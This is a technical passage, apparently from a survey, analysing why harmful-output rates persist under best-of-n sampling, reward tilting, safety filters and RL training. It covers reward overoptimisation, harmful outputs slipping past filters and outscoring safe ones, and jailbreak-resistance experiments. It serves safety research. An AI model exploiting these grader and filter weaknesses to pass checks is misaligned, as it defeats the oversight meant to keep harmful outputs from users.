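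A stricter cut-off can lower the floor. If the grader accepted only 1% of harmful outputs and 70% of safe ones, it would divide the odds of harm by 70, and the floor at p0 = 10% would be 0.16%. It would also reject 30% of safe outputs. When a grader gives fine-grained scores, raising s has a similar effect to tightening the cut-off, because only the top-scoring outputs keep much probability. The harmful-output rate then keeps falling only if outputs become increasingly safe near the top of the score range.

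### The turning point

Suppose the scores of safe outputs follow a bell curve with variance v_safe, and the scores of harmful outputs follow another with variance v_harm and a mean that is D points lower. For a bell curve with mean m and variance v, ln E[exp(s · r)] equals s · m + s² · v/2. Putting this into the log-odds formula gives

change in the log-odds of harm = −s · D + s² · (v_harm − v_safe)/2.

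The first term is the exponential decline from before. The second grows with the square of s, so if harmful scores have the larger variance, it eventually outweighs the first. The odds are then lowest at s = D/(v_harm − v_safe) and return to their initial value at twice that strength.

If the gap is 3 and the variances are 1.5 for harmful outputs and 1 for safe ones, the change is −3s + s²/4. With p0 = 10%, this change determines the residual rate at each value of s.

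| Strength s | Odds of harm, relative to the base model | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1/854 | 0.013% |
| 6 | 1/8,103 | 0.0014% |
| 9 | 1/854 | 0.013% |
| 12 | 1 | 10% |
| 14 | 1,097 | 99% |

The expected score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

At this turning point, s = 6, the tilted distribution is about 18 nats from the base model, well beyond the budgets that Ziegler and colleagues set. Only about one in a billion of the base model's safe outputs scores as high as the average output at that strength. With a gap of 1 and the same variances, however, the turning point comes at s = 2 and about 2 nats, and the odds of a harmful output never fall by more than a factor of 2.7. Increasing the strength therefore backfires sooner when the grader is worse at separating safe outputs from harmful ones.

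Exact bell curves are also an idealisation. A real model has a finite number of possible outputs, so one of them has the highest score. If that output is safe, the harmful-output rate must eventually fall again, though perhaps only at strengths nobody would use.

### Overoptimisation

The turning point is an example of overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton produced the standard curves for this effect in 2022. They trained proxy graders on the preferences of a fixed gold reward model so that they could track both scores. As they optimised harder against the proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

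A grader's errors cause this because the tilt exponentiates them. Any proxy score is the gold reward plus an error, so tilting by the proxy is the same as tilting by the gold reward and then multiplying each output's probability by exp(s · error) before rescaling. If an output's score is one point too high, this multiplies its probability by 2.7 at s = 1 and by 22,000 at s = 10. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact formula for the resulting loss of gold reward, in which the error appears only through this exponential.

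As s increases, the largest errors matter more and the average error matters less. Aminian and colleagues therefore measure the grader's error with a quantity that depends on s. At s = 0 it is the mean squared error over the base model's outputs, and as s grows without limit it approaches the largest squared error on any output. Developers usually test a grader on typical outputs, so they learn about its mean error but very little about its largest.

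### A safety filter followed by a quality score

Many systems draw n outputs, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest learned quality score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* studies what happens when the filter lets a few harmful outputs through. If these tend to score higher on quality than the safe outputs, the system returns harmful outputs at a rate far above their share of the outputs that passed.

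The results depend on two probabilities for a single base output. Let A(t) be the chance that it is safe, passes the filter and has a quality score above t. Let H(t) be the chance that it is harmful, passes the filter and has a quality score above t. For any threshold t, the chance of returning a harmful output is at least

(1 − A(t))^n − (1 − A(t) − H(t))^n.

This is the probability that no accepted safe output scores above t and at least one accepted harmful output does, in which case the harmful one wins. The corresponding upper limit, again for any t, is

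1 − (1 − H(t))^n + (1 − H(t) − A(t))^n,

because a safe output must win if one scores above t and no harmful one does.

Suppose 1% of base outputs are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every accepted safe output. If t is the top accepted safe score, A(t) is zero and the lower limit on the harmful-output rate is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. Suppose instead that 5% of base outputs are safe, pass the filter and score above some threshold, while only 0.01% are harmful, pass the filter and score above it. The upper limit at n = 100 is then 1.6%. The filter could have the same false-acceptance rate in both cases.

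The second theorem covers large n. If there are thresholds t_n for which n · A(t_n) goes to zero while n · H(t_n) grows without limit, the chance of returning a harmful output approaches 100%. The condition requires a score above which we expect almost no safe outputs but a great many harmful ones. If the condition holds for some share of a set of prompts, the average harmful-output rate across the set eventually reaches at least that share.

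Even when the filter and the quality model score well on average in tests, a system that draws enough samples can still return a harmful output. The paper constructs a prompt with only two outputs. The harmful one has probability ε, barely passes the filter, and gets a slightly higher quality score than the safe one. Both models' root-mean-square error is proportional to √ε, so it can be arbitrarily small, but with ln(1/δ)/ε samples the system returns the harmful output with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is one in 1,000, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning the harmful output. The example proves that this failure is possible, but how often it happens in a real system depends on how often the quality score ranks harmful outputs that pass the filter above safe ones.

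In a simulated example, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The harmful outputs had a lower true quality than the safe ones (0.2 compared with 0.8), but the error in their quality scores had a larger standard deviation (1.0 compared with 0.2). As n increased from 1 to 8,192, the harmful share of returned outputs rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the researchers picked at random among the accepted outputs, the share stayed near 2.3%.

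### How large the effect is in a real model

The researchers also tested 714 harmful prompts from three benchmarks. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 8B, and ranked the remaining responses with one of two public reward models, Beaver and Skywork. They used a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, to identify which of the returned responses were harmful. The rates below exclude cases in which the filter rejected every response.

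| Quality score | Harmful at n = 1 | Harmful at n = 256 | Of which: no safe response passed | Of which: a harmful response outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The harmful-output rate rose with n when Beaver ranked the responses and fell when Skywork did. The responses, the filter and the harm labels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rankings. A likely reason for Beaver's result, though the experiment didn't test it, is that a reward model trained to prefer detailed and compliant answers will favour the harmful ones when the request is harmful.

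The rate rose by only about half over 256 samples, far from the near-certainty in the theorems. With ShieldGemma 2B as the filter, the rate also rose with n, but by less. The starting rate of 9.1% is uncertain because it counts every response that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier flagged, and in some of those cases the classifier, not Llama Guard, may have been wrong.

In the Skywork result, the harmful-output rate falls up to 256 samples, but it could still rise at larger n if the very highest scores belong to harmful responses.

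### Which group has the higher top score

Best-of-n returns a harmful output when the highest harmful score exceeds the highest safe score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the same comparison between correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. The mathematics is the same if we replace "correct" with "safe" and "incorrect" with "harmful".

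Going from one sample to two lowers the rate of harm if a random safe output usually outscores a random harmful one. When n is large, adding samples lowers the rate if safe outputs have the heavier upper tail, meaning that very high scores are more common among them than among harmful outputs. One condition can hold without the other, so the rate can change direction as n grows. With bell-shaped scores, it falls and then rises if safe outputs have the higher mean and harmful ones have the larger standard deviation. It rises and then falls in the reverse case.

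The researchers estimate where the best harmful score catches up with the best safe one. The largest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean. Setting the two largest scores equal and solving for n gives

n* = exp( D² / (2(σ_harm − σ_safe)²) ),

where σ_harm and σ_safe are the standard deviations. In our turning-point example, with a gap of 3 and standard deviations of 1.22 and 1, this is about e^89, or 5 × 10³⁸ samples. Best-of-n would never get there. With a gap of 2 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, n* is only about 3,000.

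The formula's estimate can be far too low when harmful outputs are rare, because it doesn't account for the size of each group. For the simulated filter example above, the formula gives between one and two samples, but we calculate that harmful outputs start to win more than half the time at about n = 550. This is mainly because smaller samples contain only a few accepted harmful outputs.

Even when the safe group has the heavier tail, grader mistakes slow the decline in the harmful-output rate as n grows. With an accurate grader, the rate on a single prompt is p0^n. Yano and colleagues show that the error rate instead falls roughly as a power of n when safe and harmful outputs have overlapping bell-shaped score distributions and the safe scores have the larger standard deviation. A benchmark curve that follows a power law could therefore reflect a few very hard prompts, as described earlier,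 or an imperfect grader on every prompt.

To see which case is common, the researchers used several public reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance, a combination that makes best-of-n improve and then get worse as n grows. None of the work discussed here makes the same comparison for safe and harmful outputs at this scale, and the pattern may differ because safety graders learn from different data.

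Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) look at errors with heavier tails than a bell curve. Yano and colleagues summarise their argument as saying that such errors dominate at high rewards and that a KL penalty can't remove them.

### Choosing the best strength

If the harmful-output rate falls and then rises, a developer can try to stop where the rate is lowest. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. They express each grader score as a rank between 0 and 1 and study how the average gold reward changes with n in best-of-n, s in soft best-of-n, or μ in Best-of-Poisson. They state that the average either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point.

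The claim that average gold reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases can't be true for every bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the grader's ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward then changes direction three times, going from 0.11 at n = 1 to 0.13 at n = 2, 0.08 at n = 7, 0.70 at n = 250 and almost zero at n = 10,000. The claim does hold for best-of-n if gold reward rises with the grader's rank up to some point and falls after it, which is a reasonable description of a grader that works well except on its highest scores.

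Their method, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of outputs with both a grader score and a gold score. For an exponential tilt of the ranks, the turning point is where gold reward and rank have zero covariance under the tilted distribution. This matches the earlier slope formula, in which the log-odds of harm stop falling when the gap G(s) reaches zero.

In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and gold reward for the top-scoring responses. Even when they did this to just the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen s had about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small graders on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and for some graders they flipped a quarter of the labels. Where the gold reward rose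 and then fell, tuning s or n recovered the peak. Some graders were so poor that the best strength was zero.

Using hedging for safety would require many labelled outputs near the top of the ranking. Among 10,000 labelled outputs, only 100 are in the top 1%, and if only one of those is harmful, the estimated turning point depends on that single output. Hedging also can't reduce the harmful-output rate below the lowest point of the curve, so it can't lower a floor.

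### Limiting how far selection can go

A second remedy restricts how much more likely any output can become. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily. The safety-hacking researchers applied the idea to outputs that pass a filter. Their method clips the quality scores to a range of width R and multiplies each accepted output's probability by

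max(0, (r − λ)/c),

where c is the price of chi-squared divergence and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier increases in a straight line with the score, whereas in a KL tilt it increases exponentially.

They prove a limit that doesn't depend on the number of samples. If κ is the share of harmful outputs among those the filter accepts, the final rate differs from κ by at most

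√( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) ),

where C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the accepted outputs. The κ here is the floor from the start of this section. With κ = 0.58% and C = 2, the theorem allows a rate of up to 8.2%.

For the paper's own chi-squared method, a tighter limit follows from a step in the proof. No output's multiplier can exceed 1 + R/c, so the harmful-output rate can't exceed (1 + R/c) · κ. When R = c, this gives 1.2% instead of 8.2%. On scores with a range of 10, a KL tilt with s = 1 can multiply the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by 22,000, while the chi-squared method with c = 1 can make an output at most 11 times as likely.

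The method limits both the damage from a bad quality score and the benefit of a good one. When Beaver ranked the responses in the Qwen experiment, the method's harmful rate stayed closer than best-of-n's to the rate from random selection. When Skywork ranked them, the method's harmful rate at n = 256 was 8.7%, against 6.8% for best-of-n. Because the method starts from the outputs the filter accepts, it also doesn't correct for the harmful ones among them. The paper bounds κ by the filter's mean squared error divided by b² · q, where b is the filter's cut-off and q is the share of outputs it accepts. For our 5% example this bound is 5.8%, ten times the true floor, because the mean squared error also counts the safe outputs that the filter wrongly rejects.

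### Distrusting unusual outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, say that the chi-squared approach, which Block helped propose, is overly conservative in practice. They object that it penalises all departures from the base model equally, including genuine improvements. They instead lower the scores of individual outputs that the grader is likely to misjudge, a method called pessimism.

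One method detects unusual outputs, which the grader may misjudge, by training a small network to predict the grader's internal activations on ordinary responses from the base model. The network predicts well on familiar text and poorly on unusual text. To choose a response, the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the grader's score for each candidate and returns the one with the highest result.

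They tested this on maths and reasoning questions with Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 512 samples. The network was trained only on responses to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Test set | Selection by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grader alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Grader minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Grader alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
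| BigBench-Hard | Grader minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks unlike the training questions, the penalty reduced the decline but still left a large one. Ignoring the grader altogether worked better there than using it with the penalty.

Pessimism could fail on safety in a way these tests wouldn't reveal. It favours typical outputs, and on a prompt with p0 = 99%, the typical output is harmful. It should help most when the harmful outputs the grader wrongly rewards are strange, such as garbled text, and least when they are fluent, ordinary answers to a dangerous question.

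### Averaging several graders

Averaging the scores of several graders can reduce error if the graders make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider k graders drawn independently, whose scores are right on average for every output. They prove that as k grows, the gold reward of a model tilted by the graders' mean score approaches that of the ideal tilt, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

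In the turning-point example, suppose the extra variance of 0.5 in the harmful scores is all noise that differs from grader to grader. Averaging five graders cuts it to 0.1, which moves the turning point from s = 6 to s = 30. But if half of the extra variance comes from mistakes that all the graders share, averaging five leaves 0.30 and moves the turning point only to s = 10. Adding more graders can't move it past s = 12.

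Pass/fail graders behave the same way. Suppose two graders each accept 5% of harmful outputs and 95% of safe ones, and an output must pass both. If their mistakes are independent, the floor at p0 = 10% falls from 0.58% with one grader to 0.03% with two. If they accept the same harmful outputs, the second grader doesn't lower the floor.

Shared mistakes are likely in practice because developers often train graders on the same comparisons and start from similar language models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes there are none. They also cite experiments by Coste and colleagues, who found that averaging reduces overoptimisation, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

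### A claimed harm floor

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue, from theory and an experiment, that floors are a general feature of filtered language models.

The theory starts from the fact that a tilt of finite strength never makes a possible output impossible. Its conclusion is that if a filter can query the model at most q times per prompt, the harmful-output rate is at least some positive number c_q. But c_q can shrink as q grows, so this doesn't establish a single positive floor for all q. For example, best-of-q with a perfect grader has a rate of p0^q, which is positive for every q but approaches zero as q grows unless p0 is 100%. One of the paper's own theorems gives a lower limit proportional to 1/q. The conclusion also requires the filter to return one of the model's outputs, since a filter that always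 sent a stock refusal would have a rate of zero.

Another theorem does establish a true floor on the harmful-output rate. If certain cryptographic functions exist, it is possible to construct models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can recognise. Filtering can then fail completely in the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary language models have this property.

The experiment tested three kinds of filter on cybersecurity prompts and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The black-box filter draws several outputs and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. The white-box filter also uses length and signs of confidence. The statistical-query filter uses some of its draws to set a risk threshold and then accepts an output below it. The table gives the harmful-output rate for each budget q.

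| Model | Filter | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Black-box | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | White-box | 45% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Statistical-query | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | Black-box | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | White-box | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | Statistical-query | 32% | 20% | 17% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | Black-box | 24% | 12% | 9% |
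| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | White-box | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | Statistical-query | 25% | 13% | 10% |

All nine of these rates were still falling between q = 16 and q = 64, by 2 or 3 percentage points, although Dutt and colleagues describe them as levelling off above zero. For the largest model with the black-box filter, each doubling of the budget cut the rate by about 16% up to q = 16 and by about 13% after that, which looks more like a power law than a plateau. The Llama results are closer to a plateau, with cuts of about 10% and then 4% per doubling. Dutt and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, so it is hard to judge whether such differences are larger than chance alone would produce.

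Even if the values at q = 64 are floors, they may reflect the filters more than the models. If we treat all prompts alike, we can use the floor formula to estimate how often a filter passes harmful outputs relative to safe ones. For the largest model, the drop from 24% to 9% implies that the black-box filter passes harmful outputs about 31% as often as safe ones. For Llama, the figure is 49%. The 5% grader from the start of this section would have reduced the same 24% to 1.6%. Simple keyword scores are a weak grader, and the researchers report that much of the remaining harm was in educational or analytical answers that keywords missed.

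The harm labels also come from keywords, which creates another problem. The rule looks for features such as step-by-step instructions and exploit terminology, along with phrases that signal a refusal. A harmless explanation of how to defend against an attack could easily contain both instructions and exploit terms. If every possible answer to a cybersecurity prompt uses flagged terms, filtering cannot bring the measured harm rate for that prompt to zero, even if none of the answers is dangerous. Jailbreak tests by Nguyen and colleagues showed that keyword matching can greatly overstate harm.

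The remaining harm rate also depends on how the filter's keywords differ from the judge's. If both used identical rules, the filter would find an unflagged output whenever its sample contained one, so harm would remain only on prompts where every draw was flagged. Any other remaining harm in the table must come from differences between the two rules. Dutt and colleagues caution that their floors aren't definitive limits for all safety systems. The experiment also can't separate harm that the filters missed from harmless text that the labels wrongly flagged.

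## Does training against a safety reward reach the predicted rate?

The target of training against a safety reward is the tilted distribution, but in practice the harmful-output rate tends to stay well above the predicted one. The model learns only from outputs it samples itself, so it learns less about harmful outputs as they become rarer. In the simplest case, with no KL penalty, the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, not exponentially. This sampling limit could also help explain why PPO and GRPO achieved only about three quarters of the possible reward gain in the BeaverTails experiment.

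### Learning from the model's own samples

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. At each step, the model writes a batch of outputs and the grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt. It then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs that scored above the baseline more likely and the others less likely.

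Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that training against a safety reward directly lowers the probability of a harmful output only when the model samples that output. Otherwise, its probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the model generalises from similar outputs that it did sample.

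If the harmful-output rate is one in a million and each step uses 1,024 samples, a harmful output appears about once in 1,000 steps, and there is a 36% chance that 1,000 steps contain none. During steps without a harmful output, any further reduction in the rate has to come from indirect effects.

### Harm falls as one over training time

For a model with two outputs, one harmful and one safe, we can work out the pace exactly. The model gives the harmful output a logit a and the safe one a logit b, so the probability of harm is

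p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

and the log-odds of harm are a − b. If the safe output scores D points more, the expected reward is a constant minus D · p. Raising a by a small amount changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and raising b changes it by the same amount in the other direction. Each small training step therefore lowers a and raises b in proportion to D · p(1 − p), which gives

d(log-odds)/dt = −2D · p(1 − p).

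Here t is the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Converting from log-odds back to p brings in another factor of p(1 − p):

dp/dt = −2D · p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, the solution is approximately

p(t) = 1 / (1/p0 + 2Dt).

One factor of p arises because the model rarely samples the harmful output. The other arises because the same logit change shifts a probability by less when that probability is small. In the tilted distribution, by contrast, each unit of strength lowers the log-odds by D no matter how rare harm is.

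The table compares the two for D = 1, using the exact solution.

| Target rate | Training time from p0 = 10% | Training time from p0 = 99% | Strength s needed from p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 | 108 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 560 | 4.7 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 5,060 | 7.0 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 500,000 | 11.6 |

Once harmful outputs are rare, each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. Training is also slow at the start if the model almost always answers harmfully, because safe outputs are then rare. Reducing the harmful-output rate from 99% to 50% takes a training time of 54, the same as reducing it from 50% to 1%.

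Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each complete output, so lowering the probability of one harmful answer usually lowers the probability of similar ones. Common optimisers also rescale their updates, which can partly offset shrinking gradients. GRPO usually divides each score by the standard deviation of scores within a group of outputs to the same prompt, so the size of D stops mattering. But a group with no harmful outputs provides no information about harm, and once most groups have none, the rate still falls in inverse proportion to training time.

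### Stronger settings take longer to converge

A KL penalty adds a force that pulls the model back towards the base model. In the two-output case, the log-odds then change at a rate of

−2p(1 − p) · (D − β · F),

where F is how far the log-odds have already fallen. Training stops making progress when F = D/β, or s · D, which is exactly the exponential prediction. However, the factor p(1 − p) still multiplies everything. Near the target rate p*, the remaining distance shrinks on a timescale of

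s / (2p*(1 − p*)).

With p0 = 10% and D = 1, this is about 68 at s = 2, 3,300 at s = 5 and a million at s = 10. We solved the equation numerically to get the harmful-output rate after three training times.

| Strength s | Predicted rate | After t = 100 | After t = 1,000 | After t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.075% | 0.79% | 0.17% | 0.077% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.62% | 0.084% | 0.012% |
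| No KL penalty | 0 | 0.49% | 0.050% | 0.005% |

At t = 100 and s = 10, the harmful-output rate is more than 1,000 times the prediction. Removing the KL penalty would lower the rate only from 0.62% to 0.49%, while training ten times as long would lower it to 0.084%. A developer who trained for a fixed time at several strengths would see the rate level off as s increased, even with a perfect grader. More training would lower this plateau, so it is not a true floor.

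Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model but doesn't increase the reward's gradient away from harmful outputs. Doubling every score leads to the same tilted distribution as halving β, but at a fixed learning rate it also doubles the reward's contribution to each training step.

### Accurate graders that train slowly

The two-output model is a special case of a more general problem. The variance of its reward is D² · p(1 − p), which shrinks as harm becomes rare. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows policy-gradient training however accurate the reward is. With everything else fixed, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

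(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance 1,000-fold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance is over the starting model's outputs, averaged over the training prompts.

An accurate grader can still produce rewards with too little variance, because accuracy depends only on how the grader ranks outputs. For example, a safety grader might give refusals 1.00, harmful answers 0.99 and gibberish 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but if the model never writes gibberish, nearly all of its outputs get almost the same score.

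Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general prompts, with a high-quality reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy graders on the gold reward's preferences and made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them. The sixth grader was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.111. The other five ranked pairs of the model's own outputs correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but had variances from 0.314 to 0.630.

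Training with the squeezed grader raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate graders. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. These correlations come from only a few graders, one of which was built to be accurate but slow. In the first few passes, training with a proxy grader raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but gains from the proxies levelled off sooner.

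None of this affects best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for best-of-n. The same grader could still make training very slow when used as the reward.

Policy gradients were already known to vanish when a model is nearly certain of its output. Razin and colleagues think this has limited relevance to language models, which rarely produce near-deterministic distributions. We think it matters more for safety, because a model can word its refusals in thousands of ways and still refuse almost every time. If the grader scores all refusals about equally, the reward variance is tiny. If it scores some refusals higher than others, the variance may be large, but most of the training signal then concerns the style of refusals rather than the remaining harmful outputs.

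### Sampling harmful outputs on purpose

Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to find low-scoring outputs, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. Meanwhile, the main model continues ordinary reinforcement learning on its own samples.

The second model aims at a distribution proportional to

π(y) · exp(−k · r(y)),

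where π is the main model at that point in training. This is a tilted distribution with a negative strength, so it favours outputs that score badly but that the main model is still fairly likely to write. Since the second model only approximates this target, RePULSe weights its samples to correct for the difference. The researchers train it with a version of KL divergence that penalises missing any part of the target, because they want it to find many kinds of bad output.

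The two-output model shows why this could help. If a weight α multiplies the extra loss, the log-odds of harm fall by an additional

2α · (h − p)

per unit of training time, where h is the share of harmful outputs in the low-reward distribution. As long as h is close to 1 and p is small, the log-odds fall steadily and the rate falls exponentially. With α = 0.1, going from 10% to one in a million would take a training time of about 58 instead of 500,000. This assumes that the second model samples its target perfectly. The fast decline also ends when p falls to around exp(−kD), because safe outputs then make up much of the low-reward distribution too.

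The researchers first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough that they could calculate the harmful-output rate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. An output counted as harmful if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. To get the rate, they added the probability that the first token is listed to the probability that a listed token follows an unlisted one, which takes about 50,000 evaluations of the model.

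Without a KL penalty, PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, quickly reduced the rate of bad outputs at first, then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing the rate and ended at a much lower level, while all the methods had nearly the same average reward. We would expect this pattern from one-over-time decay, although the experiment didn't test the exact shape of the curve.

In two larger experiments, the researchers trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to elicit harmful answers.

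| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient β (strength s) | 0.2 (5) | 2 (0.5) |
| Score below which an output is bad | −5 | −7 |
| Held-out prompts, outputs per prompt | 10,000, 5 | 2,500, 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To compare methods fairly, the researchers gave each the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. Even so, at low rates of bad outputs it achieved a better trade-off between the bad-output rate and the average reward after the KL penalty.

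The experiments used the same reward model to train the language model and to classify outputs as bad, so they can't detect harmful outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. They also can't measure very small rates. With no bad outputs in one run's test sample, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit on the bad-output rate of 0.006% for the smaller model and 0.03% for the larger one.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers used an automated method to find a ten-token suffix for each of ten prompts, then drew 1,000 outputs per prompt. RePULSe reduced the share of prompts with at least one bad output, but ten prompts are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

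RePULSe's advantage depended on enough training time. With weaker KL penalties, and therefore higher strengths, models took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat ordinary methods when both made the same number of passes through the prompts, but it fell far behind when the ordinary methods used the same number of samples as RePULSe and made twice as many passes. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win eventually at these strengths too, with much more computation. They also warn that a starting model that is already fairly safe may produce too few bad outputs for the second model to learn from.

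Other ways of using low-scoring samples can backfire. The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on them, with their average score as the baseline. This reinforced bad outputs that scored above that average, and the model soon learned to produce them. RePULSe avoids this by lowering the probability of every output it draws from the low-reward distribution.

### A sweep of the KL coefficient

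Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied β directly in *Safety Instincts*, an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained models with GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts and measured how often the models resisted 20 kinds of attack. In the table, the residual rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column is our extrapolation from the first two rows, assuming a constant gap between safe and harmful scores.

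| β | Strength s | Attacks resisted | Residual rate | Constant-gap extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.00003% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | Effectively 0 |

Doubling the strength from 100 to 200 divided the odds of a successful attack by about four. A further fiftyfold increase divided them by less than six. The last step removed two thirds of the remaining successful attacks, but capabilities were noticeably worse at the highest strength, with BigBench-Hard down 5.6 points and HumanEval, a coding test, down 3.7. The best scores on both came at β = 0.005.

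The reward in this experiment was the model's own confidence, not the score of a learned safety grader. For each output, the researchers averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over all tokens and used the negative of that average as the reward. Lower entropy means the model is more confident, so more confident outputs earn a higher reward. This works as a safety reward if the model is more confident when it refuses than when it gives a harmful answer. In tests on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones.

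That gap is only about one standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random harmful response would be more confident than a random safe one about 24% of the time. The exponential prediction also doesn't strictly apply, because the tilted distribution requires a fixed score for each output, and this reward changes with the model's confidence during training.

Even so, the strengths are far too high for these models to have reached a tilted distribution. GRPO rescales scores, so s applies to scores measured in standard deviations within a group. At s = 100, a score one standard deviation higher would multiply an output's odds by exp(100). With a fixed amount of training, β probably mainly limited how far the model could move, which would explain why lowering it further made so little difference.

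The mix of attacks could also flatten the curve. In the researchers' main test on Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model resisted more than 99% of attempts with 19 of the 20 attacks, but just over 90% with RandomSearch, which repeatedly changes a prompt at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. If one attack in 20 succeeds 9% of the time and the others never do, the average success rate across all 20 is 0.45%.

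Shen and colleagues also trained models with a separate reward model, which is closer to the safety rewards considered so far. This reduced successful attacks from 15.7% to 12.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.9% for the confidence reward, and from 17.2% to 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each result comes from a single setting, so they don't show how either rate would change with β.

### What later fine-tuning can undo

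Developers often fine-tune a model for another purpose after its safety training, and this can make harmful outputs more common again. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained five models for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though it fell less for larger models. Most fine-tuning settings produced a divergence of up to 0.3 nats per token, and beyond that level helpfulness collapsed as well.

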